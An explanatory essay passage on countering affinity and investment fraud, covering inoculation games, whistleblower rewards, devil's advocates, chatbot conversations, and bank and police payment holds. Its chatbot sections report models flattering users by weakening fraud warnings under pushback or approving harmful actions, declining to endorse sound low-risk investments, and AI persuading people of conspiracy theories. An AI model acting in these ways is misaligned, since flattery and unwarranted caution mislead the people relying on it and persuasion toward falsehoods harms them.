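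One group played a scam game for about 15 minutes, another watched awareness videos and read safety tips, and a third played an unrelated dinosaur game. Everyone judged five scams and five genuine offers before and afterwards. The scam-game group recognised more scams than either other group and kept the improvement 21 days later. The researchers did not recontact the dinosaur group, so some of the lasting gain may come from having taken the test before.

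Immediately after the game or the videos, people also distrusted some genuine cashback offers and discounts, but this distrust had faded after 21 days. The trial measured judgments about invented offers, so it is unclear how much money the training would save.

*A Survey of Scam Exposure, Victimization, Types, Vectors, and Reporting* (2024) cites other trials with similar results. In an experiment by Robb and Wendel, inoculation helped people detect fake government emails more than general tips did. In work by Burke and colleagues, education made people less susceptible to fraudulent investment pitches.

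To prepare players for affinity fraud, the game would have to teach a different lesson, that an honest friend can be wrong about where the money came from. A cousin who describes a payout is not giving a fake testimonial. Someone who has learned this lesson is better able to give a warning and to accept one.

Promoters can use the same technique by discrediting critics in advance, which also pairs a forewarning with a rebuttal. A teacher who reaches the group before the promoter could describe this trick, so that members will see a promoter's warning about critics as a possible sign of fraud.

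Roy and colleagues did not test their game against a promoter's message. It probably matters whether people play the game before or after they hear the promoter, because someone who already believes that critics are envious may take the game's lesson as an envious attack.

### Making it less costly to object

In a group where several people have private doubts, an anonymous poll could reveal them without anyone having to speak first. beforethemeeting's *Conviction by Proxy* argues, without data, that an anonymous doubt should carry weight because somebody really holds it. In a family of five, the others may guess who raised the doubt, and in a promoter's chat group, the organisers could fill the poll with fake votes. A false alarm does little harm, since the group only has to discuss the doubt.

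There is much more evidence about whistleblowers in companies. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007) covers the reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 19 percent of them, industry regulators 16 percent, the media 14 percent, auditors 14 percent and the SEC 6 percent. A 2009 version of the paper found that people were significantly more likely to blow the whistle if they had access to information or could earn a reward. Concern for reputation mattered little, except to journalists in large cases.

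The rewards came mainly from cases of fraud against the government, in which American law lets a private citizen sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. Dyck and colleagues found that these rewards helped detection without increasing frivolous suits. One reason may be that the expense of suing deters people with weak cases. If a suit costs the whistleblower $50,000 and pays $500,000 if it succeeds, someone with a 30 percent chance of winning gains $100,000 on average, while someone with a 2 percent chance loses $40,000.

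Later research on whistleblower rewards is also favourable. Constantine Cannon's *Whistleblower Reward Programs Work, Harvard Business School Study Says* summarises a 2021 study of court records and career profiles, which found that larger rewards did not mainly encourage meritless reports or discourage employees from reporting internally first. Constantine Cannon is a law firm that represents whistleblowers, so it has an interest in the result. Chicago Booth's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?* reports that Heemin Lee compared companies subject to state reward laws with others and found that the laws can help deter fraud.

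All this applies best to people who work for the fraudster. One employee allegedly asked Backward Hat's chief executive each month what return to post, and so had the kind of information that Dyck and colleagues found important. A sceptical nephew knows only what the family has told him, and few people would report an uncle for money.

Legal protection for whistleblowers is also of limited use to someone who warns relatives. It shields employees from retaliation by their employers, but it can't stop a relative from cutting off contact. Rewards for reporting mostly bypass the group by sending the evidence to a court or regulator. If the accusation is false, investigators waste time and an honest business has to defend itself.

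### Appointed and sincere dissenters

A group can also appoint a devil's advocate to argue against whatever most members favour. In two 2001 papers, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared people playing this role with people who really disagreed.

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of the experiments. Each participant considered a compensation case and learned that two others agreed with her in favouring a low award. A fourth person, B, either agreed too or argued for a high award. In some of the groups where B argued for a high award, B seemed sincere, and in others the experimenter had openly asked B to play devil's advocate. The researchers wrote B's arguments in advance and kept them the same in both conditions.

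Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had heard the devil's advocate mostly thought of further support for the view they already held, while sincere dissent led people to consider the case more widely. In the other paper, groups with a sincere dissenter also produced more and better solutions than groups with a devil's advocate, whether or not they knew the advocate's private view. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth suggests that it is hard to argue properly with someone who is only pretending.

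These results are compatible with the hidden-profile experiments, in which groups with a devil's advocate did better than groups in free discussion. An appointed critic may be better than no critic and worse than one who really disagrees. Nemeth's team also counted thoughts and solutions, not whether a group reached the right answer.

A family that wants to test an investment should therefore ask who actually has doubts before assigning anyone the role of devil's advocate. The role could still be useful as cover: a niece who is privately worried could bring up the rented mailbox "because it's my job tonight", and nobody would have to take it as an accusation. If the investment is sound, the family has only spent an evening on the exercise. Bénabou's argument for protecting dissenters before bad news arrives supports assigning the role routinely, though no experiment described here tested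 this in a family.

### Conversations with AI

Someone giving a warning also needs good evidence, and chatbots may be able to provide it. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. An AI model then argued against those reasons. Belief fell by 0.79 standard deviations in one experiment and 1.15 in another, and the reduction lasted at least two months.

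To find out why this worked, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed parts of the conversation one at a time in *Just the Facts*. The 2,193 participants rated their confidence in the theory from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the average rating beforehand was about 81.

| What participants experienced | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| **Study 1** | |
| The original kind of conversation | 10.9 points |
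| The AI aimed to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The AI's replies were about half as long | 13.8 |
| The AI tried to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |
| **Study 2, with a newer model** | |
| The original kind of conversation | 14.6 |
| One message tailored to the participant's reasons | 11.8 |
| A conversation about something else | 1.4 |

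Facts and reasoning accounted for most of the conversations' effect. The other differences within Study 1 were small enough to be due to chance. Costello and colleagues also cite an experiment in which the conversations worked about as well when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. These results are encouraging for a warner, who could use a chatbot to find the relevant facts, check them, and send a relative one careful message.

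The result also held among people who said that most or all of those close to them shared the belief. The conversation lowered their belief by 7.3 points more than the unrelated chat did. But people who had found earlier counterarguments weak changed their minds less. They may have been more stubborn to begin with, or a badly argued warning may make the next one less effective.

The average effect is still modest for someone deciding whether to invest. In Study 2, confidence fell from 80.5 to 65.9 percent, about as much as a warning with a likelihood ratio of 2 would lower it. A member that confident in a promise to double their money would still have reason to pay. But about 23 percent of those who started above the midpoint ended below it, compared with 1.5 percent after the unrelated chat.

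There is also less evidence to cite against a new fraud than against the claim that the Moon landings were faked. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to theories about current events, which are closer to a scheme launched last month. But people who give up a conspiracy theory do not have to accept that their savings are gone, and none of these experiments involved people who were sending money to a fraudster.

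### Chatbots that agree too readily

Investors may consult a chatbot, and it might tell them what they want to hear. Powdthavee (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, using seven language models as financial advisers. In 3,360 conversations, simulated investors asked about 12 investments that ranged from index funds to frauds. Half of the investors began by saying they were keen to invest.

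The models warned strongly against the frauds, scoring 4.64 out of 5 with keen investors and 4.57 with neutral ones. None of their first replies endorsed a fraud, while 13 to 14 percent of the replies from human volunteers in the same role did. When the investor pushed back, for example by saying that other people had invested, GPT-4o mini's warnings weakened by 2.33 points on average, while those from Claude and Gemini became slightly stronger. These are older models, and a real victim might leave out the details that reveal the fraud.

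The models also endorsed fewer low-risk investments than the humans did, 44.1 percent compared with 78.3 percent, although they almost never warned against them. A family that treats a lack of endorsement as a warning would turn down many good investments.

Powdthavee contrasts these results with a study by Cheng and colleagues, in which 11 models approved of users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did, even when the actions involved harm or deception. People may like this because it makes them feel better about a wrong choice (Fortune, 2026). So a chatbot's answer may depend on the question. A grandmother who asks whether 60 percent a month is plausible will probably get a firm warning. If she asks whether her grandson was rude to call her friend a crook, the chatbot may take her side, which she may hear as support for the friend.

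Promoters can use the technology too. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that AI could also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. Later corrections reversed the effect, and instructing the model to give only accurate information greatly reduced it. One model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories, but a fraudster can choose a model that doesn't.

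### Reaching the victim directly

Police sometimes know that someone is being defrauded before the victim does. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) describes Operation Level Up, in which agents contact people who appear to be caught in cryptocurrency investment scams. In 2025 they notified 3,780 people, 78 percent of whom had not known about the fraud, according to KTVU's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report*. The FBI estimates that the warnings saved them more than $225 million, or about $60,000 each. The estimate depends on how much they would have gone on to pay without the warning, which nobody can observe.

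An official call can look like a scam. The FBI has warned that criminals impersonate its staff to defraud past victims again, so a suspicious victim has good reason to hang up. For some kinds of scam, *It didn't feel right but I needed a job so desperately* (2026) suggests that people might be better off checking with a community organisation than with the authorities. In an affinity fraud, though, the promoter may be recruiting through that organisation.

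### Holding the payment

Banks can delay a payment without persuading anyone. Since 30 October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than before if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud, according to CMS's *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 (SI 2024/1013)*. They must tell the customer and cover any interest or late fees the delay causes, according to ITV News' *Bank payments could be delayed by three days* (2024).

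A three-day hold on a transfer gives a daughter time to call, but Jen McAdam needed three months of evidence before she stopped believing in OneCoin. A bank may also see nothing suspicious in a transfer to a cousin.

Most payments that a bank holds as suspicious may be legitimate. Suppose a bank handles 100,000 payments, 100 of them fraudulent, and its software flags 60 percent of the frauds and 1 percent of the rest. The bank will stop 60 frauds and delay 999 honest payments. This can still be worthwhile, because the honest payments eventually arrive, while stolen money is usually lost.

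Since October 2024, Britain has also required banks to reimburse many scam victims, which gives banks a reason to look harder for scams. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of the PSR's APP scam policies* (2026) covers this rule but not the 72-hour delay. The value of comparable scams fell by about 21 percent, or £73 million a year. Banks with the worst records improved most, which Frontier Economics takes as a sign that the rule worked, although unusually bad records tend to improve anyway. Losses on international transfers, which the rule does not cover, rose by £39 million a year.

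The 21 percent figure includes only scams that victims reported within six months of paying. Many Ponzi schemes keep their investors happy for longer than that, so the figure is weak evidence about affinity fraud.

In the United States, brokers who suspect that someone is exploiting an older customer can hold a withdrawal for up to 15 days. They must also offer customers over 65 the chance to name a trusted contact whom the firm can call (Rininger, 2023). *Deputizing Financial Institutions to Fight Elder Abuse* (Carlin, Umar and Yi, 2022) measured the effect of state laws that permit such holds and calls. States adopted the laws at different times, which allowed a comparison of counties with and without them. Reported abuse fell by 0.3 cases per county per month by the second year and 0.6 by the fourth. FBI data also showed a fall in financial crimes against older people.

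The effect was stronger where older people were more isolated, perhaps because the broker's call took the place of a relative who would have objected. Victims of affinity fraud are seldom isolated, and their trusted contact may be a family member who recruited them. But if the contact is sceptical, the call lets that person object while the money is still in the account. The American Bankers Association's foundation reports that differing state laws complicate holds and that banks need legal protection when they place them.

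Singapore allows the longest interruption to payments. Under a law that took effect on 1 July 2025, police can order banks to restrict the accounts of someone they believe will send money to a scammer. The first order covered a 75-year-old woman who had sent about S$600,000 over several years to a man who used AI on video calls to pose as Elon Musk. According to Mothership's *S'pore woman, 75, thought she was speaking to Elon Musk* (2026), she rejected explanations from her daughters and the police and planned to sell her S$2 million flat. Doctors diagnosed her with psychosis in late 2025, so her resistance may not be typical.

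Each restriction order lasts 30 days, and police can extend it up to five times, for about six months in total. Of the 12 orders issued by 15 February 2026, nine were still in force, two had reached the limit and police had lifted one because the danger had passed, according to *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs, 2026).

Singapore uses orders restricting access to a person's money only as a last resort, while victims made the transfers themselves in 80.8 percent of scams reported in the first half of 2026, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). A mistaken order would be much worse than a delayed payment, because the person would have to ask the police for access to their own money. Ten of the 12 people who received orders had asked for living expenses, and the police approved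 their requests.

The woman's daughters called the order the best thing that had happened to their family. In March 2026 their mother still believed she had been helping Elon Musk.
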